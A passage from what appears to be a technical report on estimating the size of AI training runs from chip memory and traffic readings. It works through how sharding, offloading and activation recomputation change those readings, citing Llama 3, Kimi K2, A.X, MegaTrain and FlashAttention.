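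The replicas divided the optimizer states among themselves. They added up the gradients in 32 bits and stored them in one of two ways. When each replica had at least twice as many texts per step as the pipeline had stages, every replica kept all of its gradients, as in stage 1. Otherwise the replicas divided the gradients, as in stage 2. With 2,048 texts per step, each of the 128 replicas got 16, which is few enough for stage 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adds that Meta kept the gathered weights after the forward pass so that the chips didn't have to fetch them again.

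That gives the following estimate for an average chip:

| State | Calculation | Memory per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 × 3.16 billion | 6.3 GB |
| 32-bit gradients | 4 × 3.16 billion / 128 | 0.1 GB |
| Optimizer states | 12 × 3.16 billion / 128 | 0.3 GB |
| Total | | 6.7 GB |

Undivided gradients would briefly take more memory during the backward pass. Across the cluster, the model states take about 110 terabytes, which at 16 bytes per parameter would imply 6.9 trillion parameters, 17 times the real number. Counting activations makes the error much larger. Meta puts the memory needed for the model and its activations at more than 700 terabytes, or about 43 gigabytes per chip. Dividing 700 terabytes by 16 bytes gives 44 trillion parameters.

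Meta also trained the model on 8,192 chips, with 64 replicas. Each replica would then get 32 texts, so by Chu and colleagues' rule it would keep all its gradients. The model states would take 19.6 gigabytes per chip and 160 terabytes in total. The same model's states would therefore take more total memory on the smaller cluster than on the larger one.

Even within a replica, the chips don't all hold the same amount of data. The first pipeline stage starts several microbatches before the first backward pass reaches it, and it must keep all their activations. It also holds the table that converts tokens into numbers. Chu and colleagues found that the first stage could run out of memory while later stages had plenty free. Meta removed one layer from the first stage and one from the last, leaving the model with 126 layers instead of 128. In a test on a scaled-down model, this lowered peak memory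 use by 5 gigabytes. A regulator who multiplied one chip's reading by 128, the number of chips in a replica, would get a different answer depending on the chip.

### Other recent runs

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, split its 1.04-trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 across chips in a way that works on clusters of different sizes. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes spreading each replica over 256 Nvidia H800 GPUs, using 16-way pipeline and 16-way expert parallelism. Each replica's 16-bit weights and 32-bit gradients take about 6 terabytes, or 24 gigabytes per chip. On a large cluster, the optimizer states are split across so many replicas that each chip's share is negligible. On a small one, the developers can move some of these states to the host computer's memory. In either case, each chip holds about 30 gigabytes of model states.

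You can't determine the size of the cluster from one chip's reading, and the total depends almost entirely on that size. On 256 chips, the states in HBM add up to 7.7 terabytes, which gives an estimate of 480 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, less than half the true number. On 2,048 chips, they add up to 61 terabytes, which gives an estimate of 3.8 trillion.

| Run | Chips | Chips per replica | Replicas |
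|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 128 | 128 |
| Kimi K2 | any multiple of 256 H800s | 256 | 1 or more |
| A.X K1 | 1,024 H200s, later 1,536 | 128 | 8, later 12 |
| A.X K2 | 512 B200s | 64 | 8 |

*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of about 73 days in which the developers added 512 chips after the first several days. The number of replicas rose from 8 to 12, so the memory that the weights took up across the cluster would have risen by half while the model stayed the same size. *A.X K2 Technical Report* explains that for A.X K1's successor, SK Telecom's 688-billion-parameter A.X K2, the developers cut the number of pipeline stages from 16 to 8 because a B200 has more memory than an H200. Each chip then held twice as large a share of the layers.

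Layouts can also depend on which machines are free. According to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the Japanese model's developers tested the feasible layouts on whatever servers they were given and chose the fastest, keeping the model, optimizer and batch size the same. A change in occupancy during a run could easily come from a layout change like this.

### What sharding does to traffic

Some kinds of sharding reduce a chip's HBM occupancy more than its traffic. With tensor or pipeline parallelism, each chip stores and reads only its own part of the weights, so occupancy and traffic shrink together. With ZeRO stage 3, each of the D data-parallel chips stores 1/D of the model but still calculates with every weight, and it has to write each gathered layer to HBM before reading it.

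Stage 3 adds 2 bytes of writes per parameter in the forward pass and 2 in the backward pass. This raises the traffic for each microbatch from about 8 bytes per parameter to about 12, half of which are writes. Passing weights on to other chips adds more reads.

If a 400-billion-parameter model with 126 layers and a hidden size of 16,384 is divided over 128 chips with stage 3, each chip stores 50 gigabytes of model states but moves about 4.8 terabytes of weights and gradients per microbatch. For a microbatch of 8,192 tokens, activations add at least 1.6 terabytes. Dividing the total by 12 bytes per parameter gives 533 billion parameters, which is a third too high but far closer than any estimate from the chip's occupancy. The regulator would still need to know that the developer was using stage 3, and when each microbatch began and ended.

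The largest runs may rarely use stage 3 in this way. Chu and colleagues explain why Meta rejected it for Llama 3 405B. A forward pass does 2 operations per token for each 2-byte weight, so a pass over 8,192 tokens does 8,192 operations per byte sent. An H100 can do about 19,800 operations in the time Meta's network takes to deliver one byte, so the chips would have spent much of their time waiting. Kimi K2 used stage 1, and the A.X reports describe memory savings comparable to stage 2. A regulator could reasonably start by assuming that a very large run uses a layout like these, though faster networks might make stage 3 more practical.

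Sharding also shrinks the update burst, which is the best indicator of a model's size when the model fits on one chip. In the 16,384-chip run of Llama 3 405B, each chip updated only about 25 million parameters. At 30 bytes per parameter (with 32-bit gradients), that is 0.7 gigabytes of memory traffic, and the burst would last less than a millisecond, far too short for today's monitoring tools.

But the bursts, unlike occupancy, could be used to estimate the model's size without counting replicas. The replicas divided the optimizer states, so only one chip in the cluster updated any given parameter. Adding up the bursts from all 16,384 chips would give about 12 terabytes, or 30 bytes for each of the 405 billion parameters. This is a deduction from the layout, and testing it would require much finer counters. The method would fail if the developer used plain data parallelism or hybrid sharding,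 where several chips update the same parameter.

### Finding out which chips form a replica

The most direct solution is for the developer to declare the layout. The declaration would be short, listing the size of each kind of parallelism, the ZeRO stage and the number formats. The cloud operator may not have this information. Meta says its own scheduler, which assigns servers to training jobs, has no information about how a job divides the model. It receives only placement rules, such as allocating servers in multiples of two per rack, and the training program arranges the rest.

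A regulator could check a developer's declaration against the memory readings. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* gives formulas that predict memory per GPU from the layout, and compares them with 454 experiments on A100s and H100s. The prediction also depends on the text length and the microbatch size, so the developer would have to declare those too, and update the declaration whenever the layout changed.

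The declaration would also have to define its terms carefully. When Meta moved Llama 3 405B to texts of 131,072 tokens, it split each text over 16 chips and reduced data parallelism from 128 to 8. Splitting texts this way, called context parallelism, doesn't divide the weights, so the cluster still held 128 copies of them. A regulator who took 8 as the number of copies would be wrong by a factor of 16.

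Traffic on the links between chips could be a separate check, because each kind of parallelism uses them differently. According to Chu and colleagues, a tensor-parallel group communicates four times in every layer, and a context-parallel group once per layer. Pipeline stages send data between pairs of chips whenever a microbatch moves to the next stage. Replicas that use ZeRO stage 1 or 2 can communicate only once per training step, to combine gradients and share the updated weights.

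Chips that exchange data only at that point probably hold copies of the same part of the model, so the number of chips in such a group would give the number of replicas. Under stage 3, the chips exchange weights at every layer, which would suggest that they share one copy. The chips' locations are another clue, since Meta keeps tensor parallelism within a rack and pipeline parallelism within one zone of the network, and lets only data parallelism cross between buildings. To use these clues, the regulator would need to know which chips were communicating. A byte counter on each chip's network port wouldn't show that, so the records would probably have to come from the network switches.

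## Offloading: when the model is kept outside the chip's memory

AI chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors (CPUs), which have their own memory. This host memory is much slower than HBM but much larger, often 1 to 2 terabytes or more. Offloading means keeping some of a training run's data there, or on the server's solid-state drives, and moving it to the chip when needed. If developers only shard a model, all its states are still in HBM somewhere in the cluster, but if they also offload, a regulator could read the HBM of every chip and still miss most of the model.

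### Streaming one layer at a time

A chip works through a model layer by layer, so it needs only one layer's weights in HBM at any moment. The newest offloading systems keep the whole model in host memory and stream it through the chip. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, describe a training step that works like this:

1. The host sends the first layer's weights to a buffer in HBM. While the chip runs that layer's forward pass, the host sends the second layer's weights to another buffer.
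2. When the chip finishes a layer, it frees that layer's buffer for the next set of weights. It keeps activations only once every few layers.
3. For the backward pass, the chip takes the layers in blocks, starting with the last. It receives each block's weights again to recalculate the missing activations, and then a third time, in reverse order, to calculate the gradients.
4. The chip sends each layer's gradients to the host as soon as they are ready.
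5. The CPU runs the optimizer and changes the weights in host memory.

The second buffer lets the chip calculate while the next weights load. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, training slowed by 31%. The CPU updates the weights because Adam does so little arithmetic per byte that moving its averages to the chip and back would take longer than running the update on the slower CPU.

### From ZeRO-Offload to MegaTrain

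*ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) moved the gradients, optimizer states and weight update to the host but left the 16-bit weights on the chip. This let one V100, an older Nvidia chip with 32 gigabytes of HBM, train a model with 13 billion parameters instead of about 1.4 billion. That model's weights take 26 gigabytes, so HBM occupancy still limited the model's size, but at 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16.

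Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021) removed that limit the same year with *ZeRO-Infinity*, which built on stage 3 of ZeRO and moved the weights off the chip as well, to host memory or solid-state drives. They trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on a server with 16 V100s, and one with 32 trillion parameters on 512 V100s. In both cases the chips had only half a byte of HBM per parameter. If a single layer was too large for a chip's memory, the program could split it into tiles and process them in turn.

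In February 2026, *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye) reported training models with up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200, which has 141 gigabytes of HBM, in a server with 1.5 terabytes of host memory. Horizon-LM keeps 12 bytes per parameter on the host: 2 for the weights, 2 for the gradients and 8 for Adam's averages. A 120-billion-parameter model therefore takes 1.44 terabytes, nearly all of the host memory. Horizon-LM saves 4 bytes per parameter by not keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Without that copy, small updates could be lost to rounding in a long run, although fine-tuned models of 7 and 14 billion parameters did as well on math problems as models trained by other methods.

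MegaTrain followed in April 2026. It shares most of its researchers and much of its design with Horizon-LM and repeats many of the same measurements, so it is not independent confirmation. It also keeps all persistent states in host memory and trains models of up to 120 billion parameters on the same H200 server. Yuan and colleagues tested smaller models on an A100 with 600 gigabytes of host memory and on a GH200, which combines a chip like the H100 with a CPU and 480 gigabytes of host memory.

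| Model size | MegaTrain, GH200 | MegaTrain, A100 | ZeRO-3 with CPU offload, A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 284 | 128 | 36 |
| 14 billion | 264 | 122 | 10 |
| 32 billion | over 250 | 114 | out of memory |

All speeds are in trillions of operations per second. The 14-billion-parameter row is the source of the claim that Horizon-LM and MegaTrain reach up to 12.2 times the throughput of ZeRO-3 with CPU offload. That ratio is probably so high mostly because ZeRO-3 performed badly on that machine. MegaTrain was 3.6 times as fast as ZeRO-3 with 7 billion parameters, and 1.84 times as fast with 14 billion on the GH200.

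Later systems run on several chips at once. In *SlideDP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (September 2026) reported 1.8 to 2 quadrillion operations per second on four H100s, or 45 to 50% of the chips' combined peak speed, for models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. For a 14-billion-parameter model, SlideDP was 11% faster than the best speed they measured with everything in HBM, because the freed memory allowed a batch eight times as large.

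Two months later, the same group published a system for mixture-of-experts models in *OOM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with 122 billion parameters on four H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, its model states alone would have filled more than 24 H100s.

### What occupancy measures when the model is elsewhere

Horizon-LM's design gives an upper limit on the HBM it needs:

HBM in use ≤ c₁ × P + c₂ × K × A + W

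- P is the size of the largest layer's weights, in bytes.
- A is the memory that one layer needs for activations and temporary data.
- K is the number of layers between the points where the program stores activations.
- W is a fixed amount of working space.
- c₁ and c₂ are small constants that allow for extra buffers and stored activations.

P depends on the model's hidden size, but not on its number of layers or directly on its total number of parameters. Yuan and colleagues tested this by adding layers to a model to grow it from 7.6 billion parameters to 43 billion, and the memory allocated on the chip stayed at 3.83 gigabytes. Making the layers five times as wide instead raised the allocation to 53.6 gigabytes.

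The formula slightly underestimates memory use, because activations stored between the forward and backward passes grow with the number of layers, unless the program moves them to the host too. They also grow with batch size. In another MegaTrain test, a batch of 158 texts of about 1,000 tokens each brought memory use to 74 gigabytes.

Developers also have a good reason to fill whatever HBM is left over. Keeping activations on the chip saves transfers and recalculation, so SlideDP can choose a policy that uses nearly all the memory. Its tests on A800s, a version of the A100 with the same 80 gigabytes of HBM, used 64 texts per chip:

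| Model size | Peak HBM, fixed policy | Peak HBM, tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 11.1 GiB | 77.3 GiB |
| 8 billion | 14.9 GiB | 69.0 GiB |
| 32 billion | 26.5 GiB | 71.8 GiB |

Eight times as many parameters took only 2.4 times as much memory with the fixed policy, while the smallest model used the most memory with the tuned policy. The extra 45 gibibytes (GiB) or more per chip made training 2% to 8% faster. A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.

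With offloading, a regulator therefore can't calculate an upper limit on model size by dividing live memory by bytes per parameter. An H200's 141 gigabytes would hold the states of about 9 billion parameters in ordinary training with Adam, or 35 billion with the leanest recipe, which uses 4 bytes per parameter, but Horizon-LM trained a model with 120 billion.

### What it costs to move the weights

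The 16-bit weights of a 120-billion-parameter model take up 240 gigabytes. Most servers connect the chip to the host by PCIe, a standard link for add-on hardware. MegaTrain's H200 server uses fourth-generation PCIe and gets about 26 gigabytes a second in each direction. Each training step transfers the weights to the chip three times.

| Link | Speed in one direction | One copy of the weights | Three copies |
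|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen4, as measured | 26 GB/s | 9.2 s | 28 s |
| PCIe Gen5, rated | 64 GB/s | 3.8 s | 11 s |
| GH200's internal link, rated | 450 GB/s | 0.5 s | 1.6 s |

The GH200 row is only for comparison, since its 480 gigabytes of host memory couldn't hold this model's states. An H200 could read 240 gigabytes from its own HBM in 0.05 seconds if they fit. The gradients add another 240 gigabytes per step, but they travel in the other direction and can overlap with the incoming weights.

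A larger batch makes this affordable, because the weights take just as long to arrive whether the chip uses them for one token or a hundred thousand. The two times to compare are

transfer time = 6 × N / B

calculation time = 8 × N × T / F

where N is the number of parameters, B is the link's speed in bytes per second, T is the number of tokens in the batch and F is the number of operations the chip does per second. The 6 comes from three copies at 2 bytes per parameter. The 8 is the usual 6 operations plus 2 for recalculating activations. Transfers stop slowing the chip down when

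T ≥ 0.75 × F / B

The number of tokens needed per batch doesn't depend on the model's size. At 400 trillion operations per second, or about 40% of the H200's peak, and a transfer rate of 26 gigabytes per second, the chip needs about 11,500 tokens per batch.

| Tokens in the batch | Transfers | Calculation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 s | 2.4 s | 28 ms |
| 11,500 | 28 s | 28 s | 2.4 ms |
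| 100,000 | 28 s | 240 s | 2.4 ms |

Horizon-LM's own estimate counts only one incoming copy per step, which would lower the minimum batch to about 4,000 tokens. Both batch sizes are small for training. But mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches, because the host must send every expert while each token uses only a few. The 122-billion-parameter model trained with OOM has 10 billion active parameters, so by the higher estimate it would need about 12 times as many tokens, or 140,000 per chip. Its largest batch had about 260,000 tokens per chip.

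Activations are different, since a larger batch produces more of them. Offloading only the input to each layer takes little bandwidth, and Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that 1 to 4 gigabytes per second per chip was enough on 2021 hardware. Offloading all the activations can be too much for the host. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which describes training software for the Olmo language models, reports that its developers tried this and gave it up because a server's eight chips would have sent about 3 terabytes per second to host memory, more than that memory could accept over any link. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes a compromise in which the developer chooses which parts of each layer send their activations to the host.

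### Memory is not computing power

A server that can hold a very large model may still be far too slow to pretrain it. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilization, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 8,000 years on one chip. A server with eight H100s would need 1,000 years, and would take 100 years to reach the European Union's lower threshold of 10²⁵.

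| Speed | Chip-years for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 264 trillion operations per second (MegaTrain, 14 billion parameters) | 12,000 |
| 40% of peak | 8,000 |
| 55% of peak | 5,800 |

*SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) reports the 55% figure for training a 13-billion-parameter model on eight GH200s, using texts of a million tokens. Better software could improve these numbers somewhat, but no offloading system can exceed the chip's peak speed, and even at that speed, reaching the threshold would take more than 3,000 chip-years.

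A developer that can reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days has little need to offload the weights. At 40% utilization, it would need about 32,000 H100s, which together have 2.6 petabytes of HBM. A model with 2 trillion parameters needs 32 terabytes for its training states, or just over 1% of that. Large runs may still offload smaller items, as Moonshot AI does with some of Kimi K2's optimizer states on its smaller clusters. But a regulator looking for frontier pretraining runs probably doesn't have to worry that a developer is hiding one by keeping the model in host memory.

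Fine-tuning a 120-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100-class chip could do in about two days. Yuan and colleagues designed Horizon-LM for this kind of work (instruction tuning, alignment and adapting a model to a specialized field), not for pretraining. In 2021, Rajbhandari and colleagues similarly argued that one server with 16 V100s had enough computing power to fine-tune GPT-3 in a reasonable time, but that without offloading, more than eight such servers were needed just to hold the model.

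Such a run uses less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so it adds little to a model's compute total. It matters if the regulator wants to know who can modify large models. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of HBM, enough for the model states of 40 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, but their owner could fine-tune a larger model by offloading.

### Readings that would restore the link to model size

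In the streaming example, each step brings 720 gigabytes to the chip over the host link and sends 240 gigabytes of gradients back. Dividing the outgoing bytes by 2 bytes per parameter gives 120 billion parameters. In ordinary training, the link mostly carries text, which takes only a few bytes per token, and an occasional saved copy of the model, so a steady flow of hundreds of gigabytes per step would be an obvious sign of offloading. Nvidia's monitoring tools already report PCIe traffic, and one reading per second is enough to follow steps that last from half a minute to several minutes. The measured traffic also includes weights that come from solid-state drives.

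The regulator would still have to know how the program uses the link. With several chips, SlideDP can send every chip a full copy of the weights, or send each chip a share and let the chips exchange the rest. It can also add up the gradients on the chips and return one total, or return every chip's gradients separately. Traffic for the same model on four chips can therefore vary by up to a factor of four. Offloading activations adds traffic, and keeping weights in HBM reduces it. In one test of OOM on a 35-billion-parameter model, keeping the experts of 23 of the 40 layers on the chips raised HBM use from 11.4 to 64.8 gibibytes and shortened the step from 8.5 seconds to 5.

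HBM traffic is a weaker substitute. It still grows with the total number of parameters, because the chip writes each incoming layer to HBM and reads it back. But the writes arrive at only 26 gigabytes per second, about half a percent of an H200's memory bandwidth, and would be hard to distinguish from activation traffic. There is also no update burst to measure, because the CPU does the update.

**Host memory in use.** This reading plays the part that HBM occupancy plays in ordinary training. The systems differ in how much they store:

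| System | Host memory per parameter |
|---|---|
| MegaTrain, adding layers | about 10 bytes |
| OOM, 122 billion parameters | 14 bytes |
| SlideDP | 15 bytes |
| Other systems compared with SlideDP | 21–25 bytes |

MegaTrain's measured figure is below the 12 bytes its design requires, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the table's figures are accurate, 1.5 terabytes of host memory in use would suggest a model of 60 to 150 billion parameters. That range is wide, but far more informative than the HBM reading. Batch size can distort this estimate too. In SlideDP's tests with offloaded activations, the same 14-billion-parameter model used 262 gibibytes of host memory with 32 texts per chip and 502 with 128.

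Host memory also holds the operating system and other programs, and the customer may control the software that reports how much is in use. Installed capacity is harder to misstate. Without using its drives, a server with 1.5 terabytes of host memory can hold at most 125 billion parameters at 12 bytes each. Drives raise that limit a lot. The servers Rajbhandari and colleagues used each had 28 terabytes of drive space, enough for 1.4 trillion parameters at the 20 bytes per parameter that ZeRO-Infinity assumes.

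A regulator might also be able to detect offloaded data without these counters, because a timed test can show when a chip has to fetch data from outside its HBM.

### Chips that share an address space with their host

On some newer hardware, the CPU and the AI chip share one address space, so a program running on either can refer to data the same way wherever it is stored. This makes the chip's memory less distinct from its host's, which has opposite effects on different designs.

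In Nvidia's GH200 and its successor, the GB200, the CPU and the AI chip still have separate memories, joined by a very fast link. The AI chip can read host memory directly, without first copying the data into HBM, so an HBM traffic counter may miss those reads. Offloading also slows training much less on these chips. Lian and colleagues calculate that a GH200 can stream weights at over 60% efficiency with only four texts of 1,024 tokens, even if transfers and calculations don't overlap. They trained a model with 25 billion parameters on a single GH200, and for models small enough to train without offloading, their system was up to 67% faster than standard PyTorch training. A regulator should count both memories for these chips. A GH200 with 96 gigabytes of HBM and 480 of host memory has 576 gigabytes in total, enough for the model states of 36 billion parameters at 16 bytes each.

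AMD's MI300A puts CPU and GPU cores in one package, where they share the same 128 gigabytes of HBM. Offloading optimizer states to the CPU therefore leaves them in HBM, where an occupancy counter would still count them. The reading would include the CPU's own programs and data, but it would again give an upper limit on the model's size, unless the developer also offloaded data to drives.

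## Activation recomputation: trading stored data for extra calculation

Offloading moves activations to slower memory. A developer can also discard them during the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. This is called activation recomputation or activation checkpointing. It doesn't change the model states, but it changes how much other data HBM holds, how many operations the chip performs and how many bytes it moves.

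In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016), Chen, Xu and colleagues adapted the idea from automatic differentiation, the study of how programs can calculate derivatives. They divided a network's layers into segments and stored only the output of each segment. The backward pass processes one segment at a time, starting with the last. It runs the segment forward again from the preceding stored output, calculates the gradients and discards the segment's activations.

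If n equal layers are divided into k segments, memory must hold k stored outputs plus the activations of the n/k layers in the current segment. That sum is smallest when k = √n, so a 1,000-layer network needs room for about 63 layers' activations. In a test on a 1,000-layer image-recognition network, recomputation cut memory use from 48 gigabytes to 7. It adds one forward pass to each training step.

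### Full and selective recomputation

Full recomputation usually treats each transformer layer as a segment. The program stores only the layer's input, which takes 2 bytes for each hidden value (one of the h numbers that represent a token between layers). For a model of GPT-3's shape processing one text of 2,048 tokens, these inputs take about 5 gigabytes across all 96 layers, compared with 275 gigabytes for storing all the intermediate values. The backward pass also needs about 3 gigabytes of working space for the layer it is recalculating.

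Selective recomputation discards only the activations that occupy a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to rebuild. Korthikanti and colleagues chose the attention scores, which account for 80 of the 114 bytes that a GPT-3 layer stores per hidden value. The program keeps the queries, keys and values (attention's three input arrays) and rebuilds the scores from them.

| What the program stores | Bytes per hidden value per layer | GPT-3's shape, one 2,048-token text |
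|---|---|---|
| Everything | 114 | 275 GB |
| Everything but the attention scores (selective) | 34 | 82 GB |
| Layer inputs only (full) | 2 | 5 GB |

Full and selective recomputation also differ greatly in how many operations they add. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, which is a third of the combined work of the forward and backward passes. For selective recomputation on GPT-3, Korthikanti and colleagues report 2.7% more operations. The two multiplications they list as repeated add only about 0.9%, so the paper's formula may overstate the increase, but both figures are small.

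They also timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model on A100s:

| Method | Forward pass | Backward pass | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recomputation | 7.7 ms | 11.9 ms | 19.6 ms | – |
| Selective | 7.7 ms | 13.2 ms | 20.9 ms | 7% |
| Full | 7.7 ms | 19.5 ms | 27.2 ms | 39% |

Full recomputation added 39% to the combined time of the forward and backward passes, instead of the expected 33%, because the backward pass overlaps some of its communication with calculation. The backward pass therefore takes less than twice as long as the forward pass, so repeating the forward pass adds a larger share of the total time. In whole training runs, Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation added 30% to 40% to run time.

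### What happens to each reading

**Occupancy** falls while the parameter count stays the same. Suppose one replica of the GPT-3-shaped model processes ten texts at once, and a regulator divides its live memory by 16 bytes per parameter:

| Method | Model states | Activations | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recomputation | 2,800 GB | 2,750 GB | 347 billion |
| Selective | 2,800 GB | 820 GB | 226 billion |
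| Full | 2,800 GB | 77 GB | 180 billion |

The model has 175 billion parameters, so recomputation improves this estimate by removing data unrelated to the parameters. Because the model states stay on the chip, live memory still gives a valid upper limit on model size, unlike with offloading. Correcting for activations without knowing the recomputation method risks a large error. A regulator who assumed that activations took up a third of memory would be off by 55 billion parameters in the full-recomputation case.

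Full recomputation raises the number of operations from 6 per parameter per token to about 8. If a counter recorded 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for such a run, the 6 × N × D formula would give about 0.9 × 10²⁶, so the run would cross the 10²⁶ threshold only if repeated operations count.

Korthikanti and colleagues compared two ways of training a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s. Useful operations came to 42.1% of the chips' peak speed with full recomputation, and 54.2% with selective recomputation and a better way of splitting activations. Including the repeated work brings both figures to about 55% or 56%, so a measure of how busy the chips are would not reveal the difference.

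A regulator can't simply subtract a quarter from the count either. In *Know What You Need*, Ahmed and Oyallon (2026) tested a method that recalculates only the most important parts of each layer and skips the rest in the backward pass. When they kept two thirds of the parts, total operations in the affected layers fell to the level of ordinary training. The largest model in their main tests had only 488 million parameters, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by up to 2.5%.

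Recomputation can raise or lower memory traffic. Full recomputation reads the weights a third time for each microbatch and repeats the forward pass's activation traffic. For the 3-billion-parameter model from the earlier traffic calculation, this raises the minimum traffic from 970 gigabytes per step to about 1,230. But each step also takes 4 seconds instead of 3 at the same chip speed, so traffic per second hardly changes (about 310 gigabytes instead of 320). Arithmetic intensity stays close to 1,200 operations per byte, so a regulator comparing traffic with operations would see nothing unusual.

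### FlashAttention: more operations, less traffic

Recomputation reduces traffic when the program can rebuild the data inside the processor's fast memory. The main example is *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which calculates attention exactly without storing the scores in HBM.

Standard attention code multiplies queries by keys to get scores, which it writes to HBM. It reads the scores back and applies softmax, which turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. It writes these weights to HBM, then reads them back to multiply them by the values.

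FlashAttention loads a block of keys and values into fast memory, then works through the queries block by block. It calculates each small block of scores, uses it immediately and discards it. Softmax needs the total over all of a token's scores, which the program doesn't have until the last block, so FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running total for each token and rescales the partial result when a new block changes them. At the end it saves the output and these two numbers per token. The backward pass loads the queries and keys again and uses the saved numbers to rebuild the attention weights in fast memory.

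Dao and colleagues measured the forward and backward passes of attention on an A100, using GPT-2 medium's dimensions and texts of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention performed 13% more operations than standard attention, but HBM traffic fell from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4 and run time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. According to their analysis, traffic falls because standard attention's traffic grows roughly as s², where s is the text length, while FlashAttention's grows as s² × d² / S, where d is the size of each attention head and S is the number of values that fast memory can hold. With d = 64 and room for about 50,000 values, d²/S is about 1/12, not far from the measured ratio of about 1/9.

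Current kernels still work this way. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for Nvidia's B200 whose backward pass does five matrix multiplications, one of them to rebuild the scores. With the two in the forward pass, attention in training takes seven multiplications instead of six. At GPT-3's size and text length, the extra multiplication adds less than half a percent to the whole model's operations.

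By their analysis, the processor's internal memory and its unit for calculating exponentials now limit speed, and an HBM meter measures neither. Later kernels mainly change what the forward pass saves. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) keeps queries and keys in 4 bits and rebuilds the attention weights from them. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) saves the inverse of each token's total, which removes some repeated work from the backward pass.

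So most developers now get the reduction from 275 gigabytes to 82 automatically, because it comes with the attention kernel. They still choose how much of the remaining 82 to recalculate. According to Ahmed and Oyallon, developers commonly keep the results of the large matrix multiplications and recalculate the results in between, which take less computation. By their figures, a Llama-type layer then stores about 25 bytes per hidden value.

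### Batch size, text length and splitting

Once the attention scores are no longer stored, activation memory is proportional to the number of tokens in a microbatch. In the GPT-3-shaped model, four texts of 2,048 tokens take the same 330 gigabytes as one text of 8,192. Halving the microbatch saves as much memory as recalculating half the activations, so an occupancy reading doesn't show which was done.

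Splitting activations across chips lowers the reading on each one in the same way. Tensor parallelism divides the activations inside the large multiplications, but every chip in the group keeps its own copy of some others, which take 10 bytes per hidden value. Korthikanti and colleagues removed this duplication with sequence parallelism, which gives each chip a different part of the text for the steps between the multiplications. With eight chips in the group, the GPT-3-shaped model needs the following for one text:

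| Method | Activations per chip |
|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, no recomputation | 56 GB |
| Adding sequence parallelism | 34 GB |
| Adding selective recomputation instead | 31 GB |
| Adding both | 10 GB |
| Tensor parallelism, full recomputation | 5 GB |

Pipeline parallelism doesn't reduce activation memory on the first stage. With p stages, the first stage holds 1/p of the layers but keeps their activations for p microbatches, so adding stages shrinks only the model states on that chip.

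Activation memory is therefore weak evidence of model size. One text takes 82 gigabytes in the 175-billion-parameter model, but that much could also come from 15 texts in the 3-billion-parameter model, or from about 250 if the smaller model used full recomputation.

As with offloading, developers may fill the memory they save. Korthikanti and colleagues describe a schedule that stores all the activations for as many microbatches as will fit and recalculates the rest. Later pipeline stages have fewer microbatches waiting, so many of those stages need no recomputation. The schedule raised useful speed by less than one percentage point, because selective recomputation already added little computation. But a chip using such a schedule would have nearly full memory whatever the size of the model.

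### What recent large runs recalculate

Mixture-of-experts models have made activations a larger problem, because each token produces a set of them in every expert it visits. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* breaks down the memory for training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs. Before any savings, each GPU would need 199.5 gigabytes, of which activations take 131. Recalculating three cheap steps saves 42.4 gigabytes for less than 5% more computation:

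| Step | Memory saved per GPU |
|---|---|
| Expanding the compressed keys and values in attention | 30.4 GB |
| Normalization | 8.2 GB |
| The simple function inside each expert | 3.8 GB |

Reordering one multiplication saves another 26.3 gigabytes with no overhead, and 8-bit storage saves about 16 gigabytes. If these savings are additive, activations fall from 66% of the GPU's memory to about 40%, with the same model on the same chips. Recalculating whole layers would save more, but it would require about 33% more computation and repeat the communication that sends tokens to their experts.

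SK Telecom made a similar choice for its model A.X K1. *A.X K1 Technical Report* says the developers recalculated the expansion step in attention and the feed-forward layers (the ones that process each token separately), even with texts of only 4,000 tokens. They rejected full recomputation because it slowed training by several tens of percent in early tests. *DeepSeek-V4* describes recalculating most of the values passed between layers and all the normalized layer inputs, but none of the expensive operations. DeepSeek's developers mark individual arrays for recomputation, and the software finds the fewest steps needed to rebuild each one.

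Some very large runs still use full recomputation. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, the largest of which has 1 trillion parameters, reports that recomputation takes 25% of compute. This is probably the same extra forward pass that others count as 33%, since the pass adds 2 operations to the usual 6, which is a third of the original total and a quarter of the new one. The developers then found that skipping the last part of each expert's recalculation made training about 7% faster for the larger models and up to 10% faster for the smaller ones.

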